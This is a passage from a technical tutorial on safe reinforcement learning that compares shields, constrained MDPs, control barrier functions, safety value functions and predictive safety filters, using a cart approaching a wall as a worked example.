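Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. At speed 2 and distance 4, for example, the cart's agent would choose between slowing down and holding speed. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, passing on safe actions unchanged and replacing unsafe ones with safe ones. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

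A preemptive shield needs an agent that can choose from a changing list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield can work with a finished policy that wasn't designed for one, but it has to stay on because the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, since it never experiences their consequences.

In a driving simulation, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the agent's score. The agent received only screen images, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real machine would need a reliable way to measure such quantities.

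### Shields for environments with unavoidable risk

If every action carries some risk, however small, the winning region is empty and the classical shield has nothing to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a model with transition probabilities instead. For each action a in the current state, they compute val(a), the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve after taking a. If m is the smallest of these values, the shield allows a when

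δ · val(a) ≤ m

where the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.001, the limit is 0.002, but if the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the limit is 0.8. This relative limit ensures that the agent always has something to do.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the game Pac-Man, looking ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, it rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four ghosts it stayed at zero. The ghosts could surround the player over more steps than the shield looked ahead.

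This shield doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. The value val(a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the shield lets it take extra risk at every step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The last step has an unavoidable 10 per cent risk, and each of the first two offers a choice between no risk and another 10 per cent. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky choice both times, because neither choice doubles the remaining risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent, which is more than double the unavoidable 10 per cent.

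Even with a fixed limit on the risk of each step, the risk adds up over a run, as it does at level II. With a 0.001 chance of a violation at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To limit the risk of the whole run, the shield has to keep track of how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding a "safety level" q to the state, which is the highest probability of a future violation that is still acceptable. It starts at the limit p for the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a level to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

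- the average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed q;
- no state may get a level below the smallest risk achievable from it.

Suppose q is 0.01, and the cart's next step leads to dry track with probability 0.9 and to ice with probability 0.1. The agent can assign a risk of 0.01 to both. If it can avoid all risk on the dry track, it can instead assign 0 there and 0.1 to the ice, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This lets it save its risk for the situation where risk is most useful.

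Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules, including those the agent tries during training, keeps the risk over the whole run at or below p. If the smallest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. For p = 0, the method reduces almost exactly to the classical shield.

They tested it on six small environments, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, with limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent per run. The shielded agent met the limit throughout training and earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. However, the method requires knowledge of the transition probabilities that matter for safety. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities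 while the agent explores and recompute the shield as the estimates change, so its protection depends on the quality of the estimates.

### Why a positive risk limit is harder than a limit of zero

The classical shield keeps the agent safe and does not change any policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in general when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

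For example, a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has one harmless action and one fatal one, and the agent's risk of dying must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, but one that picks it in both always kills the agent. When the agent proposes the fatal action in room A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in room B. Blocking the action would interfere with a policy that picks it only in room A and so meets the limit. Allowing the fatal action in both rooms would let through the policy that always kills the agent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to divide the risk between the rooms before the coin lands.

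Heck and colleagues' own solution works with agents that don't declare anything. It starts from the classical shield and goes through a log of the agent's intended choices. It adds a choice to the allowed set only if the worst policy the enlarged set permits would still meet the limit. The table compares this log-based shield with the classical one and a variant of Jansen and colleagues' shield that limits the added risk at each step. Each cell gives the risk of a run and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

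| Task | Risk without a shield | Limit | Classical | Step-based | Log-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 10% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10%; 20% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 1% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 1%; 79% |
| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 20% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; about 100% | 20%; 66% |

In these three cases, the step-based shield was either as strict as the classical one or had no effect. The log-based shield used nearly all the permitted risk, much as CPO does with a cost budget. The classical column is the relevant one for a hard constraint. In the corridor, zero risk meant blocking 98 per cent of the actions this agent chose. Heck and colleagues had trained it for reward alone.

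### A shield for hypersonic flight

Aircraft and robots have continuous states, so a designer must divide them into finitely many bins before using these algorithms. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) does this for a simulated aircraft whose state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass. The hard constraints limit air pressure on the vehicle, structural load and heating, and keep the speed between Mach 4 and Mach 15. The agent chooses among 20 actions, which combine five angles of attack with four throttle settings.

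The division produces roughly 10,000 bins, each with one representative state. For each representative and each action, a simulation computes the state one time step later. The action passes if it violates no hard constraint and leads to a bin still in the set. Rastgoftar then prunes the bins as in the grid computation, repeatedly removing those without a passing action. For the simulated flights, Rastgoftar instead describes the pruning as removing bins that cannot reach a goal region through passing actions. The agent learns using only the actions that remain.

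The published result is a single flight. The aircraft starts with a flight-path angle outside the desired range of ±5 degrees, returns to that range and settles near its cruising altitude of 35,000 metres and speed of 2,500 m/s. It violates no hard constraint. Rastgoftar does not report the number of violations during training or compare the results with those of an unshielded agent.

The pruning proves safety only for the table of bins, although Rastgoftar describes the method's safety as guaranteed. The real aircraft is rarely at a bin's representative state, and it can behave differently when it starts from another state in the same bin.

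The continuous cart shows how this can fail. Suppose each bin covers 1 m of position and 1 m/s of speed, with its midpoint as the representative, and each step lasts half a second. The bin with positions from 5 to 6 m and speeds from 3.5 to 4.5 m/s is then represented by 5.5 m and 4 m/s. From there the cart needs 4 m to stop, and the wall is 4.5 m away. The pruning keeps this bin because full braking leads through a chain of bins that ends with the cart at rest before the wall.

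A cart at 5.9 m and 4.4 m/s is in the same bin, but it needs 4.84 m to stop and has only 4.1 m. After one second of full braking, it is at 9.3 m and moving at 2.4 m/s. The pruning has removed the bin the cart is now in, so the shield has no allowed action for it, and the cart hits the wall. Rastgoftar's training procedure includes a reset for flights that violate a hard constraint, which would be unnecessary if the shield prevented such flights.

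Smaller bins reduce this error but don't remove it, so a proof has to cover every state in a bin. The shield-building tool in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) starts only from bins that lie entirely within the allowed set. Set-based methods then compute a region containing every state reachable from a bin and allow the action only if that whole region is safe, which makes the shield more conservative. According to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), a grid that fits the dynamics badly can leave no safe strategy, even where a simple grid in other coordinates would work. Control engineers often avoid bins and compute limits on the action directly from the equations of motion.

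### Shields compared with CMDPs

A shield restricts the actions in each state, whereas a CMDP limits an average over whole trajectories and so can allow some crashes. If its model is correct, a classical shield prevents every crash from any starting position in W.

Shields and CMDPs also differ when a crash is unavoidable from some starting positions. Suppose one run in 100 starts so close to the wall that the cart cannot stop. No policy can then meet a CMDP budget of zero, so the CMDP has no solution, but a shield still protects the other 99 runs.

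The CMDP, however, needs no model and suits costs that build up gradually. Wagner and colleagues note that shielding typically needs an accurate model and can require a lot of computation.

The difference narrows when a shield limits the risk of a whole run. If a crash ends the run and has a cost of 1, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are in effect solving an undiscounted CMDP with budget p. Unlike CPO, their method keeps every policy it tries within the budget. *ProSh* (2025) applies a similar shield without a model of the dynamics, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates future costs.

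A designer can also combine both methods by training a policy on a CMDP in simulation and adding a classical shield at deployment. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every action. The shield sets the probabilities of blocked actions to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to one.

Suppose the grid cart is at distance 3 and speed 2, and its policy assigns probability 0.70 to slowing down, 0.29 to holding speed and 0.01 to speeding up. Speeding up would make a crash unavoidable, so the shield removes that action and rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.71 and 0.29. CMDP training tends to leave small probabilities on unsafe actions like this one.

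*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) similarly combines a Lagrangian penalty during training with a correction of each action during use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian training is not a hard safety filter and notes that physical systems often need safeguards during both training and use.

With the shield in place, the constraint holds from every state in W if the model is correct, even if the policy is poor. The CMDP training still helps, because a policy that has learned to avoid the wall needs fewer corrections. However, the corrections change which states the cart visits, so the costs measured in training no longer apply exactly. For example, if the CMDP also limited brake wear, the extra braking could push the wear over that limit, so the designer would have to measure it again with the shield on.

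## How is a limit on state turned into a limit on actions in continuous systems?

A shield is one kind of safety filter, a component that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it risks violating the constraint. For continuous states and actions, control engineers usually build the filter from the equations of motion instead of a finite table. The cart's constraint is on its position, but a filter can change only its acceleration, so the filter needs a rule that turns a limit on position into a limit on acceleration. Control barrier functions, safety value functions and predictive filters all provide such a rule. In their basic forms, they assume the equations are exact.

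### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. A safety filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it for systems in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

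The cart has this form, since dp/dt = v does not contain the action and dv/dt = a. By the chain rule, the rate of change of h is then also linear in the action:

ḣ(s, a) = ∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·g(s)a

Here ∇h is the gradient, which lists how fast h changes with each state variable. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in some region containing the safe set has a permitted action with

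ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s))

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh for a constant rate κ > 0.

The main theorem states that the system never leaves the safe set if it starts there and its controller always satisfies this inequality. It has two further conditions. The gradient of h must not be zero anywhere on the boundary h = 0, and the controller's action must be Lipschitz continuous in the state. For α(h) = κh, the reason is easy to see. A quantity that falls at exactly the rate κh decays exponentially, and h falls no faster than that, so

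h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−κt)

The right-hand side never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for closed and bounded sets. If at least one controller can keep the system inside such a set and the gradient condition holds, then h satisfies the inequality for some α.

Older barrier methods did not allow h to decrease at all. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues consider this too restrictive in the interior of the set.

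### A barrier for the cart

The obvious candidate for the cart is its distance to the wall, h = 10 − p. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −v

which does not contain the acceleration. With κ = 1, the inequality becomes v ≤ 10 − p. At p = 5 and v = 4 it holds whatever the cart does, so the filter accepts a proposed acceleration of +1 m/s². About 0.2 seconds later the inequality fails, and it still contains nothing that the filter could change. The action appears only when h is differentiated a second time, so engineers say that this constraint has relative degree two. Most constraints on a robot's position share this problem.

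Subtracting the braking distance solves it. For a cart moving towards the wall, let

h = 10 − p − v²/4

ḣ = −v − (v/2)a = −v(1 + a/2)

With κ = 1, the inequality ḣ ≥ −h now limits the acceleration:

a ≤ 2h/v − 2

At p = 5 and v = 4, the cart has 5 m of track left and needs 4 m to stop, so h = 1 and the acceleration can be at most 2/4 − 2 = −1.5 m/s². If the policy proposes +1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −1.5 m/s². Full braking makes ḣ zero, which satisfies the inequality everywhere in the safe set, so the filter always has at least one allowed action to choose.

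If the filter did not allow h to decrease, it would require a ≤ −2 at every positive speed, so the cart would have to brake fully even at walking pace with 9 m of free track.

The rate κ sets how early the filter intervenes. In the same state, κ = 0.5 limits acceleration to −1.75 m/s² and κ = 4 limits it to 0. At κ = 6, the proposed acceleration of +1 m/s² passes unchanged. The safe set is the same for all three values, and in continuous time the theorem applies to each.

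Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing such functions in their 2019 overview. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre and defines h(s) as the smallest margin the system would have while carrying it out from s. For the cart, the manoeuvre is a constant acceleration of −2 m/s². The cart comes closest to the wall when its speed reaches zero, so h is again 10 − p − v²/4. If the cart is already standing still or moving away from the wall, the smallest margin is the current one, 10 − p. They prove that h is a control barrier function under smoothness conditions. A better manoeuvre gives a larger safe set.

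An alternative keeps h = 10 − p and limits its second derivative. Such exponential barrier functions need no evasive manoeuvre, but they can ask for more than the machine can do. With both of the method's rates set to 1, the condition for the cart is

a ≤ (10 − p) − 2v

At p = 5 and v = 4, this requires braking at 3 m/s². The brakes can provide only 2 m/s², which would still be enough to stop the cart in time.

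### The quadratic program

Many actions may satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposal a₀:

- minimize |a − a₀|²
- subject to ∇h(s)·f(s) + ∇h(s)·g(s)a ≥ −α(h(s)).

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, it even has a formula. Write the constraint as b·a ≥ c. If a₀ satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise the shortest way to the permitted region runs in the direction of b, and the filter moves along it until the two sides are equal:

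a = a₀ + b(c − b·a₀)/|b|²

For the cart at p = 5 and v = 4, b = −v/2 = −2 and c = v − h = 3. The proposal a₀ = 1 gives b·a₀ = −2, which is 5 too low, so

a = 1 + (−2)(5)/4 = −1.5

The theorem requires the program's solution to be continuous, which is not guaranteed. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) works out when it is. For the cart, the solution is discontinuous at one state, where the cart is at rest exactly at the wall. There, ḣ is zero for every action, so the filter lets through a proposed acceleration into the wall. At nearby states on the boundary, where the cart still has a little forward speed, the filter requires full braking. In theory, a cart that starts with h > 0 never reaches the discontinuity, because h shrinks exponentially but does not reach zero.

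By the same theorem, if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, the filter brings it back, provided that the inequality still has a solution there. The cart's h doesn't allow this recovery because its safe set is the largest possible one, and just outside it the filter would need more than 2 m/s² of braking. A designer can plan for brakes of only 1.5 m/s², which gives h = 10 − p − v²/3. The resulting safe set is smaller, so the cart loses the use of some track but can recover. At p = 5 and v = 4, for example, this h is −0.33, so the cart is outside the smaller set. The filter then requires an acceleration of −1.625 m/s², which the real brakes can deliver.

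Ames and colleagues' 2016 paper applies these filters to adaptive cruise control, where a car should drive at a chosen speed but must keep its distance from the car ahead. The 2019 overview reports simulations of the two-legged robot DURUS on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would make it fall. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to an F-16 test jet.

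### The safety value function

Finding a valid h takes insight into the particular machine. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces this insight with computation. It starts from a margin, a function of the state that is negative exactly in the failure set, and computes the safety value function

V(s) = the largest value, over all policies, of the smallest margin that ever occurs from s

If V(s) ≥ 0, some policy avoids failure forever. If V(s) < 0, no policy does, and s belongs to the backward reachable tube.

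The worst margin from now on is either the current one or one that comes later. This gives a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min{margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding equation adds up rewards. Here a minimum replaces the sum, because only the worst step counts.

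On the grid cart, the margin is the distance d to the wall. To give crashes a value, we let the cart keep moving by the same rules after d becomes negative. At speed 3 and distance 2, the cart's best option is to brake, which takes it to distances 0, −1 and −1. The smallest of these is −1, so V = −1. At distance 3, braking takes it to distances 1, 0 and 0, so V = 0. The two states lie on either side of the tube's edge. Unlike a shield's list of safe states, V also measures how badly the cart would fail.

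In continuous time, the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation of the type named after Hamilton and Jacobi:

min{margin(s) − V(s), max over a of ∇V(s)·(f(s) + g(s)a)} = 0

Here f and g are again the parts of the continuous equations of motion. The function V = 10 − p − v²/4 solves this equation for the moving cart, because the margin exceeds V by v²/4, which is positive, and full braking gives V its largest possible rate of change, which is zero. The barrier function found by hand is therefore also the safety value function. If a gust can push the cart forward with up to 0.5 m/s², the equation also takes the minimum over gusts, and V becomes 10 − p − v²/3.

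A filter can let every proposed action pass until V is about to become negative, then switch to the safest action. This interferes as rarely as possible, but Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that it produces jittery motion when the policy keeps driving the system toward the boundary. The filter can instead use V as a barrier function, which gradually slows the system's approach to the boundary.

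The traditional way to compute V is to solve the equation on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a shield.

### Learning the value function with a discount

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by training a neural network on sampled transitions. However, the Bellman equation above is a poor training target because it has many solutions. Suppose no margin is below −100 and the network starts with V = −100 everywhere. The right-hand side then also equals −100 everywhere, so the network already fits the equation and learns nothing.

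Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, overcame this with a discount factor γ below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) margin(s) + γ min{margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The update is now a contraction: each pass over all states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 passes. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against exact and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than a grid can handle.

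The discount changes the answer, though. Take the grid cart at speed 3 and distance 2, which is doomed. Its margins under braking are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Working backwards:

- after the crash, V = −1;
- one step earlier, at distance 0 and speed 2, V = (1 − γ)(0) + γ(−1) = −γ;
- at distance 2 and speed 3, V = 2(1 − γ) − γ².

At γ = 0.6, the last value is 0.8 − 0.36 = +0.44, so the filter would wrongly classify the state as safe. At γ = 0.9, it is 0.2 − 0.81 = −0.61, which is correctly negative. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.73.

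Discounting can make a state look safer than it is, but never less safe, because the current margin is never lower than the true V and mixing it in can only raise the result. A discounted value function may therefore classify a state as safe even when a crash is unavoidable, and this is more likely the further away the crash is. Suppose the margin stays at 1 until a crash in n steps, after which it stays at −1. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ. Even at γ = 0.99, this is positive when the crash is 69 or more steps away, and 69 steps is about 3.5 seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second.

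Practitioners therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, and the equation recovers the true safe set only in that limit. Raising γ also weakens the contraction. Shrinking an error a hundredfold can take about 460 passes at γ = 0.99, compared with 44 at γ = 0.9.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, show that a learned value function can be very inaccurate on a complex robot. They trained networks to predict whether a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, following a fixed walking policy, would later fall or hit something. With the discounted equation and γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99, the network classified as safe 49 to 60 per cent of the states that led to a fall or collision, depending on the task. The discount was probably not the main cause, because a variant that also looked one step ahead, but without this discount, did about as badly. Each one-step update passes information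 about a fall back by only one time step, so learning is slow when the fall happens much later.

Their own method looks ahead over a random number of steps, 100 on average, and uses the worst margin in that stretch as its training target. It reduced the error to between 0.2 and 6.5 per cent. On the real robot, it still classified as safe 20 per cent of the states where a violation was unavoidable in the balance task and 31 per cent in the collision task, so a filter with such error rates offers no hard guarantee.

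El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) changed the discounting itself in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, arguing that earlier discounted equations altered the meaning of the value. In their formulation, the margin shrinks towards zero over time but keeps its sign. For the doomed grid cart, the discounted margins are 2, 0, −γ², −γ³ and so on. The smallest is −γ², which is −0.36 at γ = 0.6 and negative for every γ above zero. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the shrinking margins make the value of every safe state zero, so V no longer shows how safe a state is, and a small network error can flip its sign.

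The direction of the error also depends on the task. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats problems in which the agent must reach a target as well as avoid failure. In these problems the discounted solution is conservative for every γ, and the set it classifies as safe grows towards the true safe set as γ approaches 1. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related quantity, in which the only reward comes when the system first arrives safely in a known base set. If the base set consists of the grid cart at rest before the wall, the cart at speed 3 and distance 3 arrives after three steps and gets a value of γ³. At the same speed and distance 2, it never arrives safely and gets zero. Any positive γ classifies both states correctly, because a late safe arrival still has a value above zero.

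### Predictive safety filters

A filter can also do without a precomputed function and plan an escape each time the policy proposes an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. The designer supplies a terminal safe set, which can be small, and a controller that keeps the system safe once it is there. For the cart, the terminal set could be all states in which it stands still at or before the wall. At each step the filter searches for a plan of N actions that

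- starts from the current state and follows the equations of motion,
- stays within the allowed states and actions throughout,
- ends in the terminal safe set,
- and has a first action as close as possible to the proposal.

The machine carries out only the first action, and the filter then plans again. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Sometimes the search finds no new plan of length N. The previous plan still works, because the system has just carried out the plan's first action and the remaining N − 1 actions lead to the terminal set. The filter follows those actions and searches for a new plan at each step. If it finds none before the actions run out, the system ends up in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. So if the first search succeeds and the model is exact, the constraint holds forever.

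The horizon N determines how much freedom the policy has. On the grid cart with N = 2, a cart that starts at rest never gets beyond speed 1, even with a kilometre of free track, because reaching speed 2 and stopping would take three steps, one to speed up and two to slow down. With N = 4 it can use every speed, and the filter allows the same actions as the shield, but the shield requires its whole table to be computed in advance.

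Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of the bottom, and the filter planned 20 steps ahead. With the filter, a simple learning algorithm brought the pendulum upright after eight episodes with no violations. The same algorithm broke the limit without the filter. The pendulum's equations were estimates, so this version of the filter kept its plans some distance from the limits, and its theorem guarantees safety only with a chosen probability.

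### Control in discrete steps

The barrier theorem assumes that the filter updates the action continuously. A computer instead picks an action and holds it until the next update. While the cart moves forward at constant acceleration a, its barrier function falls by

(1 + a/2) × (distance travelled)

This formula shows how long an action stays safe. At p = 5 and v = 4, h is 1 and the filter with κ = 1 chooses −1.5 m/s², which the cart can hold for 1.33 seconds before h reaches zero. With κ = 6, the filter accepts +1 m/s², and the cart leaves the safe set after 0.16 seconds, so a computer that updates every 0.2 seconds would be too slow. In continuous time, a high κ seems to improve performance without reducing safety, but in practice it requires a fast controller.

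A low rate is not always enough. Suppose the cart stands still 10 cm before the wall and the policy proposes +1 m/s². At v = 0 the inequality becomes 0 ≥ −0.1, which is true for every action, so the filter accepts the proposed one. A continuous filter would start reducing the acceleration after about 0.06 seconds. If the computer holds the action for half a second, the cart travels 12.5 cm and hits the wall.

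The remedy is to check the state at the next update instead of the current rate of change. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the discrete-time condition as

h(f(s, a)) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s)), with α(h) ≤ h

where f(s, a) is again the next state. The requirement α(h) ≤ h ensures that h cannot drop below zero in a single step. If the filter allows h to fall by at most half per step, the cart at 10 cm may accelerate at no more than 0.34 m/s². The condition is no longer linear in the action, so the program is harder to solve in general, and it covers only the moments of the updates. A fast machine could still leave the safe set and return between two of them. Control theorists have also developed barrier conditions for such sampled systems, and *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites several of them.

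### When no action passes the test

When a filter finds no acceptable action, it must still output one, because the machine keeps moving. With a barrier function, this can happen because the state is already outside the safe set, or because the function doesn't account for the machine's limits, as when the exponential one required 3 m/s² of braking. Two requirements can also conflict. If the cart carries standing passengers and must not brake harder than 1 m/s², it cannot also meet a barrier condition that requires braking at 1.5 m/s². The designer should have included the passengers' limit when computing the braking distance.

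When a program combines safety with a performance goal, such as a target speed, Ames and colleagues let the solution miss the goal but not violate the safety constraint. They add a slack variable only to the goal, to measure how far the solution misses it, and penalize the slack.

Some filters also add slack to the safety constraint itself, in case it cannot be met. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the slack leaves the solution unchanged whenever the hard constraint can be met. If the penalty is too small, the hard constraint becomes soft without any warning. In the cart's quadratic program, the penalty must be at least 2.5 per unit of slack to reproduce −1.5 m/s². With a penalty of 1, the filter would choose 0 m/s² even though a safe action exists.

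A predictive filter can fall back on its stored plan, but the plan works only if the model is accurate. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. That solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, though the system may violate its constraint during the recovery.

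A filter can also find a safe action at every step and still block the task. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists such deadlocks among the open problems of barrier filters. For example, a robot may always head straight for a goal on the far side of a long wall. The filter removes the part of its motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the goal. It stops there because its intended motion now points straight into the wall, and the filter removes all of it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyses resting points of this kind, to which the system returns even after a small push. Getting around the wall requires a better policy or a planner, because the filter considers only the present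 step.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in when they do their computation. The last row of the table gives the action each method outputs for the cart at p = 5 and v = 4 if the policy proposes +1 m/s² and the cart holds each action for half a second.

| | Barrier function | Safety value function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | equations of motion and a valid h | equations of motion or a simulator, and a margin | equations of motion, a terminal safe set and a controller for it |
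| Work in advance | finding h | solving for V on a grid or training a network | finding the terminal set |
| Work at each step | one small program | evaluating V | planning N steps |
| Safe set | usually smaller than the largest | the largest, if V is exact | grows with N |
| Action for the cart | −1.5 m/s² | −2 m/s² | −0.94 m/s² |

The value-based filter in the table is a switching filter. It predicts that +1 m/s² would take the cart into the tube, so it brakes fully. The predictive filter makes the smallest correction that still allows the cart to stay safe, which gives −0.94 m/s². After that, only full braking can keep the cart safe. The barrier filter falls between the two, with about half of its margin left after the half-second.

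All three filters protect the same safe set here, provided that the predictive filter looks far enough ahead. According to *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022), a filter's conservatism is reflected in both how much it intervenes and the size of its safe set. The cart's three filters differ only in how much they intervene. The predictive filter makes the mildest correction, which leaves the least room for error. If the brakes were slightly weaker than the model assumes, the cart would hit the wall unless the designer had tightened the constraints in advance.

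As the number of state variables grows, exact value functions are the first to become impossible to compute. Learning an approximation avoids the grid but gives up the proof of safety, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that good estimates take many samples, which are hard to collect safely on a real machine. Barrier functions take little computation to use in high dimensions but are hard to find. Computers can search for them among polynomials, but Chen and colleagues note that the computation required also grows rapidly with the number of variables.

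Predictive filters often suit larger systems better because they avoid describing the safe set, but they must solve a planning problem at every step. Schoellig and colleagues explain that this problem is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the limits are flat-sided, but becomes nonconvex if the dynamics are nonlinear. A solver can then miss a plan that exists, or fail to finish before the next action is due. When that happens, following the rest of the previous plan keeps the machine safe, but it overrides the policy, whose action may have been safe.

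## What happens to the guarantee when the dynamics are learned?

All the filters so far used exact equations of motion. If a neural network learns those equations from data, the proofs still hold, but they apply to the network's predictions and not to the machine. To extend the guarantee to the machine, the designer also needs a bound on the prediction error.

### A filter with the wrong brakes

Suppose a model has learned that the cart's brakes can deliver 2 m/s², but they can deliver only 1.6 m/s². A cart that brakes at b m/s² from speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At v = 4 m/s, the filter computes a stopping distance of 4 m, but the cart needs 5 m. At p = 5.5 m, 4.5 m of track are left, so the filter approves the state. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart then hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

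Ordinary data can easily produce such an error. Suppose the data come from careful driving, where the cart never braked harder than 1 m/s² and the brakes always delivered what the controller requested. A network can fit these data perfectly and still predict 2 m/s² for full braking. Its average error would be close to zero, but the filter depends on full braking to stop the cart.

The filter wrongly approves a strip of states with width v²/3.2 − v²/4 = v²/16. This is 0.25 m at 2 m/s, 1 m at 4 m/s and 2.25 m at 6 m/s.

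As with any rough model, the filter can stay safe by assuming the weakest plausible braking. If tests put the braking between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s², the filter uses 1.5. The stopping distance at 4 m/s is then 5.33 m, so the cart must stay at or below p = 4.67. The true limit is p = 5, so the filter is safe but leaves 0.33 m of usable track unused. If further tests narrow the range to between 1.56 and 1.68, the filter's limit rises to 4.87 and the unused track shrinks to 0.13 m.

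This works only if the range contains the true value. With a range of 1.7 to 1.9, the filter would let the cart go as far as p = 5.29, and the cart would crash. For a more complicated machine, the designer needs such a range for every state and action, and learning methods differ mainly in how they justify those ranges.

### How one-step errors accumulate

A predictive filter applies the model repeatedly, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose each one-step prediction is off by at most e. Suppose also that, under the true dynamics, taking the same action in two states that differ by D leads to next states that differ by at most LD.

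Let Eₖ be the gap between the real and the predicted state after k steps. The next gap consists of the old gap, amplified by up to L, and a new prediction error:

Eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·Eₖ + e

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up the series gives

Eₖ ≤ e(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

With e = 0.01, L = 1.2 and k = 20, the bound is about 1.9, nearly 190 times the one-step error. Halving e would add only about four prediction steps before the bound reached the same size. In practice, errors often partly cancel, but a filter that enforces a hard constraint has to allow for the worst case by keeping its planned states the full bound away from every limit.

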